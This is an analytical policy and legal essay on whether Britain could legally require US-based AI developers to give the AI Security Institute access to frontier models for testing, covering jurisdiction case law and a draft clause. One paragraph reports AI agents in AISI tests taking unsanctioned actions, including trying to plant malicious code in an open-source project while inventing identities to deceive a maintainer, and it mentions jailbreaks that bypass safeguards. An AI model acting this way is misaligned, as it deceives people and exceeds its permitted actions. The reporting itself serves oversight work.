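# UK testing duties for US-built AI models: legal reach, practical access and overlap with US evaluation

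## Who tests frontier models in Britain and the United States today

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. A handful of companies build them, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test them, often before release. They measure how much a model could help with, for example, a cyber-attack or a biological weapon, and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. Both bodies depend on developers' consent, since British law does not require a developer to show AISI a model before launch and CAISI works through voluntary agreements.

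A testing duty would legally require developers to let a public body test their models, instead of relying on their consent. Almost every company that a British duty would bind is American, which makes the duty harder to write than ordinary product regulation and is a reason to start with the existing arrangements in both countries.

### The British institute

AISI is a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. Rishi Sunak's government set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle's written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) limited its work to serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle also committed the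 institute to testing models from any country. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the Home Office.

AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of testing. In one exercise, testers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though every system they tested remained open to some form of bypass. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations. AISI can tell developers, ministers or the public what it found, but it cannot order a fix, delay a launch or fine anybody.

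AISI nonetheless gets considerable access by agreement. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a Commons committee on 8 July 2026 that AISI receives recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. He did not name Meta, Microsoft or xAI. In June, a minister had told the Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test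 latest AI models, minister says*.

### The American centre

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In 2026 it took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation is still more familiar. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and act as industry's main contact in the federal government. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour.

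On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms, which include evaluation before public release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, although CAISI leads only unclassified work.

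The two bodies do similar technical work on a similar legal footing, but AISI appears to be much better funded. Its annual budget is about £66 million and its American equivalent's is $10 million, according to an opinion column in Mint. The column also lists £240 million that AISI received from the British government in 2025, presumably spread over several years. The Budget has since added £500 million, but that sum has to cover frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the government has not published AISI's share.

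AISI and CAISI also differ in purpose. NIST says one of CAISI's tasks is to represent US interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". AISI's closest technical partner would therefore have instructions to resist a British testing duty, at least if the US government judged it burdensome. AISI has no similar task on behalf of British companies, few of which develop frontier models.

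### Where the developers are, and why it matters legally

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google and Meta elsewhere in California, and Microsoft in Washington State. xAI is also American. Google DeepMind is harder to classify because its headquarters are in London but its parent is Alphabet, the Californian company that owns Google. The common claim that Britain has no major AI developer of its own is true only if Google DeepMind counts as American.

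The location matters to a drafter because a state has two powers over a company, and they don't reach equally far. The first is the power to legislate. Parliament could pass an Act requiring a company in San Francisco to submit its next model to AISI, and a British court would apply it. Lawyers call such a duty extraterritorial because it applies to people or conduct outside the state's territory. Many laws have some extraterritorial reach, although other states may object when the link to the legislating country is weak.

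Britain's power to enforce its laws mostly stops at the border. British officials cannot enter an office in California, copy a server there or take money from an American bank account unless the American authorities agree. They can act on what the company has in Britain: a subsidiary, staff, assets, contracts with customers, permission to go on selling. The same Act could therefore affect two developers very differently, depending on how much each keeps in the country and how much it wants British customers.

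Because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, British authorities can address an order to its directors and premises there. But the London staff may not be able to comply. If an American parent controls the servers and the decision to release, and an American rule forbids disclosure, the staff would face conflicting British and American legal requirements.

### Weights and API access

"Access to a model" can mean several things, and a testing duty that does not define the phrase would invite dispute. A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and inspect its internal workings while it produces an answer. Thieves could also steal the weights from anyone who holds them, which is one reason developers guard them closely.

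With API access, the tester sends requests over the internet to the developer's or a cloud provider's servers and receives the model's answers, while the weights stay on those servers. This is the less intrusive arrangement for a British tester and an American model, but the developer controls the test conditions. It decides which version of the model answers and which filters sit between the model and the tester, and it can close the tester's account.

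In late July 2026 AISI ran 122 cyber tests on agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent here is a model that can use tools and carry out a series of steps by itself. AISI gave the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally catch hacking requests. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. eWeek pointed out that the set-up differed too much from ordinary commercial use for the results to apply directly to customers. The results do show why testers ask for more than a customer's account, which would reveal how well the filters work but much less about how the model behaves without them.

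Testers generally don't need a developer's permission to evaluate an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. CAISI, for example, has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. A testing duty matters more for closed models, which include most of the strongest systems that American developers sell.

### What a duty would change

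Under a voluntary agreement, the developer makes the final decision on which model the testers see, how early, for how long and with which safeguards removed, and it can change its mind. A duty would write those decisions into a statute, or give them to a public body acting under one, and would penalise refusal. Its drafters would have to specify many details that AISI and a developer can now settle between themselves, including what is to be tested. The July results came from agents with tools and an internet connection, so a duty that covered only the underlying model might miss the behaviour that AISI recorded.

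A right to test models also does not include a right to act on the results. In a report of 13 July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body on data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator with both rights. The regulator could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identifies harm, according to the summary in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). AISI has none of these powers. A law that only compelled access for testing would ensure that the government knew about a dangerous model, but the company would still decide whether to release it.

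A legal duty to give access could also make developers less cooperative. A developer that now voluntarily shares an early version of a model or switches off its filters might supply only what the statute requires once its obligations are listed. No one can measure that risk in advance, but it is a reason to specify the quality of access in the duty.

### Who wants a duty and who doesn't

The Ada Lovelace Institute calls AISI's technical capacity world-class, but objects that AISI relies on the cooperation of the companies it examines and has no connection to a body that could act on its findings. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill to deal with the threats that AI systems pose to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Such a bill would cover much more than model testing, and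 support for it doesn't necessarily mean support for any particular testing power.

Some of the pressure for AI legislation comes from the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in November with principles for such legislation, including testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. An American developer that accepts legislation in principle might still object to a separate British test.

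Ministers defend the voluntary system mainly by arguing that it works. In remarks carried by ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan told Reuters in August that Britain's access to models before release was "really, really unique" and that only the United States had the same. He said he would look at regulation if it became the right lever, but that public safety mattered more than "obsessing only with the mechanism". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a Commons exchange in May in which he said the government's approach combined AISI, a private assurance sector and regulation "at the point of use". On that view, the law should apply to the hospital or bank that uses an AI system, and the developer's model should be handled through science and partnership.

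The two sides largely agree about the value of the tests, but disagree about whether access will last and whether findings lead to action. The Ada Lovelace Institute clearly has the stronger argument on action, since nobody in government has a specific power to act on an AISI result before release. On access, ministers point out that companies have agreed to provide it so far. That is good evidence of the companies' attitude, but weak evidence of what would happen if a launch were urgent or Washington objected. It is also unclear whether a British statute would help if Washington objected.

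### The law as of early December 2026

No British statute requires a developer to submit a frontier model for testing, and the government has neither introduced nor committed itself to a bill that would. Legislation seemed likely in 2024, when Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and the King's Speech, in which the government announces its planned bills, mentioned requirements on those developers. Kyle had proposed a statutory code under which companies would have to share test data. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* noted at the time that neither the speech nor its briefing notes set out what such a law would contain.

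The latest King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill either. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* called the absence conspicuous, and SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* (2026) likewise found no single technology or AI bill. The Regulating for Growth Bill, announced with the speech, touches on AI, which has caused some confusion. Bacudo (2026), in *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*, explained that the bill is meant to help regulators adapt faster and let departments revise or repeal burdensome rules. Neither aim involves a duty on frontier developers.

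The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the security obligations on essential services such as health, energy and water, extend the regime to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT, and set a 24-hour deadline for reporting a serious attack. On 12 October Narayan announced plans to strengthen the bill against AI risks. Ministers committed only to "explore" changes, according to the summary in HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

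A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Its stated aim was to understand how AI cyber incidents occur and stop them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Commentators disagree about its reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse. She says a developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company uses its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, writing after MPs debated the bill in late November, complained that the AI clause is too narrow. He says it lets the government gather information once a "loss of oversight or control"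 of an agent has caused an incident, but leaves near misses to voluntary reporting.

Both pieces are opinion, and much will depend on the secondary legislation. But even Smith's reading falls short of a general testing duty. The power she describes would depend on an essential service using the model, so it would be poorly suited to pre-deployment testing, which has to happen before the model has customers.

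In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a more drastic proposal, a private member's bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to prohibit artificial superintelligence and to monitor and restrict its precursors. Such bills seldom become law without government support, and Sobel's has none.

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave the Commons Liaison Committee four principles for international agreement, including that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing their risks. He added that those experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt the principles as a "Manchester Compact". At home he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, and promised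 to pass the cyber bill, which was still not law. The official account, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), contains no promise of an AI bill. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government was putting international agreement ahead of dedicated domestic legislation. The cyber bill's new clause is therefore the only government text so far that someone drafting a testing duty could work from.

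## Writing a UK duty that applies to a company abroad

Besides the cyber bill, a drafter could use as models the British statutes that already impose duties on companies abroad. Parliament is free to pass such laws. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings gave the classic example that Parliament could make it an offence to smoke in the streets of Paris.

Under the presumption against extraterritorial effect, courts assume that Parliament did not intend an Act to apply to foreigners abroad unless the Act says so or clearly implies it. Lord Rodger gave the reasons in a 2007 case, in a passage that the Court of Appeal quoted in *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024). He said that for Parliament to assert authority over another state's subjects abroad would usually be "both objectionable in terms of international comity and futile in practice". Comity, the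 respect that states show for each other's authority, is weaker than a rule of international law, but British judges assume that Parliament wants to observe it.

A few words in an Act can make clear whether it applies to conduct abroad. The offence of torture in the Criminal Justice Act 1988 covers acts in the United Kingdom "or elsewhere". The Bribery Act 2010 covers some acts abroad by people with a close connection to the UK, and lists the connections that count. The "extent" clause, usually at the end of an Act, identifies the parts of the UK whose law includes the Act. It does not determine whether the Act binds people elsewhere.

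If a statute does not expressly say that it applies abroad, a public body has to persuade a court that Parliament implied that it does, and the threshold is relatively high. Two cases about demands for documents show how uncertain that argument can be. Neither involved AI, but a demand for documents is the closest analogy in the case law to a demand for access to a model.

### KBR: a demand that stopped at the border

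The UK Supreme Court's *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021) concerned section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987, which lets the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) demand documents from the person under investigation "or any other person". Refusal is a crime. The SFO was investigating a British subsidiary of the KBR engineering group and wanted documents from the American parent, KBR, Inc, which did no business of its own in Britain. When one of the parent's senior executives came to London for a meeting, officials handed her a notice demanding the documents.

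The High Court upheld the notice by reading into the section a requirement that a foreign company have a "sufficient connection" to the UK. The Supreme Court rejected that test because Parliament hadn't written it, and judges who added it would be rewriting the Act. The presumption applied and nothing in the Act displaced it, so the SFO could not use the section to make KBR, Inc produce documents held abroad.

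The justices gave heavy weight to the fact that Parliament had already provided another way to get evidence from abroad. Under mutual legal assistance, British investigators ask foreign authorities to obtain evidence for them, with safeguards on how the investigators use it and when they return it. The justices thought it "inherently improbable" that Parliament had refined this system while also letting the SFO bypass it by sending a letter.

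A duty on "any person" may therefore not apply to a company abroad, even though the words look broad enough to include one. If the duty is to depend on a connection with Britain, the Act has to define that connection, because a court may refuse to invent one.

### BMW and Volkswagen: a demand that reached the parent

In March 2022 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating a suspected cartel in the recycling of old cars and vans. It sent notices under section 26 of the Competition Act 1998, which lets it require documents and information from "any person". The notices covered the British subsidiaries of BMW and Volkswagen, their German parents and every other company in each group. Neither parent had a branch or office in the UK.

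BMW's British company replied that it could not obtain documents its parent held. The parent said the CMA had no power to demand them, and that answering voluntarily could breach German and EU data protection law. The CMA fined the parent £30,000 plus £15,000 a day. BMW appealed against the fine, Volkswagen sought judicial review of its notice, and both won at first instance in February 2023. The judges called the CMA's reading "aggressively extraterritorial" and limited the duty to companies with a territorial connection to the UK, and to material those companies controlled.

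The Court of Appeal reversed both rulings in January 2024. It started with the cartel ban that the CMA was enforcing, which the Act applies to an agreement that "is, or is intended to be, implemented in the United Kingdom". Companies in the United States, Canada and Japan can therefore break the ban without having an office in Britain. A separate section lets the CMA investigate such companies. Since both the ban and the investigation reached abroad, the judges saw no reason to think that Parliament had limited the power to gather evidence to the UK. Such a limit would give cartels an incentive to meet and keep their records abroad.

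The second ground of appeal concerned the British subsidiaries. The Act defines "person" to include an "undertaking", a term from EU competition law for a single economic unit, which may contain many companies. The companies in the unit share responsibility, so a subsidiary that receives a notice cannot use its lack of legal power over its parent's files as a defence. The Court of Appeal treated compliance as an internal matter for the group. This differs from ordinary company law, where each company answers for itself, and the result was possible only because Parliament had included the word "undertaking".

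### What separated the two cases

The decisive difference between the two cases was in the surrounding law. The Competition Act expressly regulated conduct abroad that was aimed at the British market, and the power to demand documents supported that rule. The SFO's power supported no comparable rule, and investigators had another way to get the evidence, through the mutual assistance system. Having a British subsidiary doesn't explain the different outcomes, because KBR had one too, and the wording was almost equally broad in both Acts.

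The CMA had no such system. It had signed a memorandum of understanding with competition authorities in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Canada in 2020, but the court gave this no weight because it was an administrative arrangement that Parliament had not enacted. On that reasoning, an informal agreement between AISI and CAISI would not count against a British testing power. A statutory scheme for obtaining test results through the US government might count against it if Parliament created both the scheme and the power and left the relationship between them unclear.

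The type of penalty also mattered, because courts are especially reluctant to read a statute as making conduct abroad criminal. Refusing the SFO was a crime, while refusing the CMA led to a civil fine. BMW and Volkswagen pointed out that the Competition Act had originally made refusal an offence. The Court of Appeal answered that the earlier offence did not settle the question, and that it should look at the Act as it stood when the CMA made the decisions under challenge, when the penalty was already civil.

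The judges also answered the objection about comity: under section 26 the CMA "may" demand documents, so it can hold back when a demand would offend another state. The CMA's counsel accepted that a dawn raid on premises abroad was "out of the question", and that fining a foreign company that ignored a notice could be difficult. The court regarded these as practical problems for a regulator that had little bearing on the powers Parliament had given it. The European Commission, whose regime the British Act copied, has worked this way for decades. It often sends its request to a subsidiary inside the EU and asks it to answer for the whole group. By 2018 it had not enforced procedural fines against companies outside the European Economic Area.

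A bare power for AISI to demand access to models would be more like the power in KBR than the one in the car makers' case. Britain has no rule on releasing frontier models for the power to help enforce, so a court would have little basis for inferring that it applied to companies in California. An Act that regulated the supply of frontier models in Britain, and included the testing power to enforce those rules, would be much closer to the Competition Act.

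Even then, it would be unwise to leave the reach to implication. City AM's *CMA wins appeal in bid to get overseas data* reports that BMW questioned whether the ruling fitted with KBR, and Hausfeld's *2024 Year in Review* records that the Supreme Court gave permission to appeal. The two questions on appeal are whether section 26 reaches abroad at all and whether a notice can make one company produce what only another company in the group controls, according to the UK Supreme Court's page *R (on the application of Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft) v Competition and Markets Authority*. BMW settled in June 2025, withdrew its appeal and had its penalty cut to zero, according to the CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features*. The court's page shows no decision on Volkswagen's appeal.

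More than 21 months passed between the notice to BMW and the Court of Appeal's judgment. That delay alone would defeat a testing duty, because a developer that litigated for that long could release several generations of models before anyone knew whether AISI had been entitled to see the first.

### Statutes that already say it

After the CMA lost at first instance, ministers amended the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill without waiting for the appeal, to confirm expressly that the CMA's information powers reach abroad, according to the law firm Ashurst. Macfarlanes' *A win for the CMA* also said the bill would close the supposed gap whatever the Court of Appeal decided. Parliament passed the bill in 2024.

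That Act also has a useful test for the British link. Part 1, which deals with the largest digital firms, applies only to a digital activity "linked to the United Kingdom". Under section 4, an activity is linked if it has "a significant number of United Kingdom users", if the firm carries on business in the UK in relation to it, or if it is likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade in the United Kingdom". A firm therefore cannot break the link by closing its London office while it keeps its British users.

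Section 69 lets the CMA demand information under Part 1. The CMA can also require a firm to generate new information and, for that purpose, to "perform a specified demonstration or test". This is probably the closest thing in force to a power to test a frontier model. But the firm performs the test and gives the CMA the resulting information. AISI's testers write their own attacks and change them as they learn how a model responds, which they could not do by sending a specification and waiting for the answer. The power also serves competition in digital markets, so the CMA could not use it to find out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

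The Online Safety Act 2023 bases its reach more heavily on users. Section 4 covers services with "links with the United Kingdom". A service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users or if UK users are one of its target markets. A service that meets neither condition also qualifies if people can use it in the UK and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a "material risk of significant harm" to individuals there. The Act expressly includes services provided from outside the country. Section 100 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to require providers to supply information and to let it watch remotely as a test or demonstration runs.

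Remote viewing comes closer to what AISI needs, because the regulator sees the system working instead of relying on a written account, but it still falls well short of free use of the model. Using the number of British users to establish a link to the UK is also awkward. The Act attaches its duties to services, and a frontier model has no users until somebody builds a service on it. Pre-deployment testing takes place before that, when the number of British users would be zero.

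The Competition Act handles this better, because the words "or is intended to be" mean that a cartel aimed at Britain breaks the law before it has sold anything there. A testing duty could similarly apply to a model that the developer offers, or intends to offer, in the UK. A drafter who copies from any of these Acts should use the current consolidated text, since Parliament amends them often.

Clause 25 of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI drafted for Alex Sobel, would let an inspector require access to "any AI system, including its interfaces, tools and technical functionality". The developer would have to let the inspector operate and test the system, and would have to provide technical help. It could watch or record the evaluation only as far as giving that help required, and could not keep the test design or detailed results. No British statute in force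 gives a public body this much access to a model. The limits on observation are useful because a developer that knew the tests could train its next model to pass them.

Its reach is much narrower. Under clause 38, a person commits an offence only if the activities take place in the UK, meaning that a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps must happen there. This covers someone who directs British work from abroad, but not activities "carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". The offence would therefore probably not cover a model that a company trained, stored and ran in the United States, and most of the models AISI wants to test fit that description. The bill also makes refusal a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, which would encourage a court to read any ambiguous wording narrowly.

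### Five links to the UK

These statutes use different facts to connect a foreign company with the UK. Five could realistically support a testing duty: a subsidiary or staff in the UK, customers there, data centres there, contracts with the UK government, and effects in the UK.

The most conventional link is a British subsidiary or staff in Britain. International law clearly allows a state to regulate companies formed under its law and people working in its territory, but it gives much less support for regulating a foreign parent merely because it owns a British company. A developer could also easily weaken the link by keeping a sales office in London without giving anyone there access to unreleased models. And a duty that depended on British staff would fall hardest on the companies that had invested most in the country. It would apply in full to Google DeepMind but might not apply at all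 to a rival that served the same customers from California.

UK customers are a better basis. Selling to people in Britain is conduct in Britain, wherever the servers are. The Court of Appeal relied on *Woodpulp*, where the EU's Court of Justice upheld applying competition law to foreign producers because they had carried out their price-fixing agreement within the common market. It was "immaterial" whether they had sold through local subsidiaries, agents or branches. The court regarded this as an ordinary use of territorial jurisdiction. The same reasoning would cover an AI developer that sold access to British businesses from San Francisco and had no British company.

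If the duty depends on having British customers, a developer can avoid it by leaving the British market or launching there later than elsewhere. Either way it would lose revenue, so the duty is harder to avoid than one based on where staff work, which a company can escape by moving them. A developer may also sell through another company, such as a cloud provider, and claim to have no British customers of its own. The law can address this in how it defines a customer. It is harder to cover a developer that keeps a powerful model for internal use, because that model has no customers in Britain.

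Data centres in the UK would give British officials something physical to inspect. If a model's weights were on a server in Hertfordshire, the state would clearly have authority over that server. But a developer can serve British users from Ireland or Virginia, and most users would not notice. Nor does a model technically need to be on British servers before its release. A duty based on the use of UK data centres would apply only to companies that used them, and would give those companies a reason to stop. The government wants data centres built in the country, so it would presumably dislike that result.

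A government contract can require testing without a statute that binds companies abroad. A department can refuse to buy a model unless the supplier agrees to let AISI test it. That condition would cover only companies that want government work, and probably only the models they sell to the state. A developer with millions of British subscribers but no public contracts would not be covered. Ministers could still start with contracts while a bill went through Parliament.

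Effects in the UK would be the widest link on which to base the duty. It would reach a developer with no British customers if its model could enable a cyber-attack on a British hospital, and it could cover a model kept for internal use. It also has the weakest support in international law. Most states accept some form of jurisdiction based on effects when those effects are direct and serious, and international law separately allows a state to legislate against threats to its security from abroad. But states disagree about how direct the effects must be, and the duty would rest on a danger that nobody can show until the model has been tested.

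When American courts applied their antitrust law to foreign companies, several countries resisted, and Parliament passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act to stop British courts enforcing American awards of triple damages. This history makes it awkward for Britain to justify a duty by effects alone, because it would be asking the United States to accept the sort of claim that Britain itself rejected.

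The duty should therefore be based mainly on the customer link. The law could add an effects test for models that a developer keeps to itself, with a high threshold and a minister's approval required for each use. The remaining three are more useful for delivering a notice or putting pressure on a company than for deciding who owes the duty.

### Applying the links to five developers

The customer link covers all five developers in the table, and an effects test would do so in much the same way. The other links cover some of them but not others. The table describes each developer's business in Britain but does not identify its registered companies. A drafter would have to get those companies' names and owners from Companies House, the official register.

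| Developer | UK subsidiary or staff | UK customers | UK data centres and government contracts | Whom the duty has to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | London office, with control of releases in San Francisco | Consumers and businesses, directly and through partners | Can run models elsewhere; a contract would cover only what it sells to the state | The US company that controls the model |
| Anthropic | London office, with control of releases in San Francisco | Consumers and businesses, directly and through cloud providers | As for OpenAI | The US company that controls the model |
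| Google DeepMind | Headquarters and research staff in London | Users of Google's products and cloud services | Google could move a model off British servers | The London business and the Alphabet companies that control servers and release |
| xAI | Weakest link: the related social network X operates in Britain but need not control the Grok models | Users of Grok, directly and through X | As for OpenAI | The US company that controls Grok, even if X delivers it |
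| Meta | Large London office, with control of releases in California | Users of its apps; anyone who downloads its open-weight models | Other people can run its open-weight models on British servers | The US parent, for closed models and for open ones before release |

Companies House records can show that a British subsidiary exists, who its directors are and who owns it, but not who can open an account on an unreleased model or switch off its filters. A notice sent to a properly registered company in London could therefore reach people who have never had access to the model.

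Google DeepMind is the difficult case. If the duty bound only the London company, Google could put the finished weights and the release decision in an American affiliate, and the London company could truthfully say that it had no power to grant access. BMW's British subsidiary gave almost the same answer. A duty on the parent alone would lose officials the advantage of having the researchers and directors within reach.

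A testing duty on Meta's open-weight models would help only if it applied before Meta published the weights, while the company could still change the model or decide not to release it. The Act would also have to treat publishing weights worldwide as offering the model in the UK. Otherwise, a developer could claim that it had no British customers because it charged nobody.

### What the clause needs

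The power should belong to the Secretary of State, since AISI is a team inside a department and has no legal existence of its own. With the definition of offering a model left aside, the part of the clause that deals with reach could be short:

> (1) The Secretary of State may by notice require a developer to give access to a frontier model for testing.
>
> (2) A notice may be given only if the developer offers the model in the United Kingdom or intends to do so.
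>
> (3) A notice may be given wherever the developer or the model is located.
>
> (4) "Developer" means the person who controls access to the model, and every other company in that person's group.
>
> (5) A company that receives a notice may not refuse access on the ground that another company in the group controls the model.

Subsection (3) deals with the presumption. It covers the company and the model separately because an American developer could otherwise accept that the Act bound it but argue that the power reached only servers in the UK. Subsection (2) supplies the connection that the High Court had to invent in KBR. The word "intend" will cause problems, because a company can say it has no plans for the UK until it launches there. A sensible definition would let officials rely on reasonable grounds, such as the developer's earlier launches or existing British contracts.

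The word "may" in subsection (1) deliberately gives the minister discretion over whether to issue a notice. Discretion was a large part of the Court of Appeal's answer on comity, and it would let officials choose when to act if American law were an obstacle. An automatic duty on every developer would be simpler and would not depend on a minister's willingness to act. With discretion, a minister under pressure from Washington could quietly issue no notices. An annual statement to Parliament of how many notices the minister had issued would at least make that visible.

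Subsections (4) and (5) make the parent and the subsidiary share responsibility. They have the same effect as the term "undertaking" in competition law but avoid the word, which would be risky in an AI bill. The Court of Appeal was able to give it a broad meaning because Parliament had modelled the Competition Act on EU law. In the Companies Act 2006, the word generally means a single company, partnership or association, and a developer's lawyers would point that out. The bill should therefore state the shared responsibility explicitly and define the group by ownership or control.

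A definition based on the developer's corporate group does not cover everyone who might hold the model. A cloud provider might store the weights without belonging to the group, and a minority investor might have a say in releases. The test of who controls access handles these cases better than a list of corporate relationships. The cloud provider should have to cooperate with testing the developer has authorised, but it would be unreasonable to make it hand over a customer's model against the customer's instructions.

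Shared responsibility also needs safeguards. The Court of Appeal accepted that a company could contest its membership of the group, and that a company that did not know the group's full extent might have a reasonable excuse for an incomplete answer. It approved of the CMA's practice of bringing its notices to the attention of both the subsidiary and the parent. A testing duty should require the same, and should oblige any developer with British customers to name a UK contact who can receive notices, to avoid disputes over whether a notice was delivered.

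Refusal should lead to a civil penalty, with criminal liability only for conduct such as faking results or destroying evidence. The Act should also allow a defence of reasonable excuse, as the Competition Act does. BMW's complaint about German and EU data protection law suggests that a developer would argue that American law forbade it to comply. Accepting that argument automatically would let Washington block the British duty, but always rejecting it would punish a company for obeying the government of the country where it is based. A better rule would require the developer to show what the American restriction forbids, apply for any permission it needs, and offer whatever part of the test remains lawful.

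## Making testing a condition of offering a model in the UK

A market-access condition would prohibit a developer from offering a frontier model in the UK until it had given AISI access for testing. This is stricter than the notice power drafted above, under which a developer could keep selling while it disputed the notice. Britain already regulates medicines this way. An American company can develop and sell a drug in the US without British approval, but it needs a British licence to sell it in Britain.

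The condition relies on the company's link to UK customers, so it has a stronger legal basis than a duty on conduct abroad. Companies can also avoid it by staying out of the British market, so those that enter have chosen to accept British rules. The condition would still have effects abroad, because much of the testing of an American model takes place on American servers. Trade agreements also limit the conditions a country may set.

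The argument from choice is weaker for a company that already has millions of British customers when the rules change. The condition should therefore apply to new models and give existing ones a transition period. The EU's AI Act, the nearest working comparison, does this by giving developers until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply.

### What counts as offering a model

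The Act's definition of "offering" has to cover models hosted abroad. The law firm Freshfields explains that, under Article 3(9) of the EU AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The European Commission's guidelines list ways of doing so, including through an API, a cloud service, a public download or a chatbot, but the Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines are not legally binding. Parliament could avoid that uncertainty by putting the list in the statute.

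API access sold from the United States to a British business clearly counts as offering a model in the UK. A harder case is a British user who disguises his location to use a model the developer has withheld from Britain. The law should excuse a developer that takes reasonable steps to keep British users out, such as checking billing addresses and blocking British internet connections. Blocking by country is fairly routine, but finer distinctions can be difficult. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from its Fable 5 model, the company's controls could not separate them from Americans, so it switched the model off for everyone, according to HSF Kramer.

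A model may also reach Britain inside another firm's product, such as legal research software. Under the EU guidelines, the model's developer is normally responsible, unless it has clearly excluded use in the EU. In that case the firm that built the product takes over the obligations, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Britain should not transfer the obligations this way, because a software firm cannot switch off the filters on someone else's model or show AISI the model's weights. It would be more sensible to leave the testing obligation with the developer and forbid the firm to sell a product in Britain that contains an untested frontier model. A clause excluding British use should protect the developer only if the developer enforces it. Otherwise the developer could formally ban British use and still collect fees from it.

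Much the same applies to a cloud company that resells access. The developer should be responsible for the offer, because it authorised the resale. The reseller, which probably knows more about the customers, should have to confirm that the developer has met the condition before opening the model to British accounts.

Downloadable weights are the most awkward case. The EU rules cover free downloads, and their exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, a measure of total computation. As with Meta's models, testing must happen before the developer publishes the weights anywhere, so a condition on British access is in effect a condition on worldwide publication. The developer could reasonably complain that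 it never chose to enter the British market in particular.

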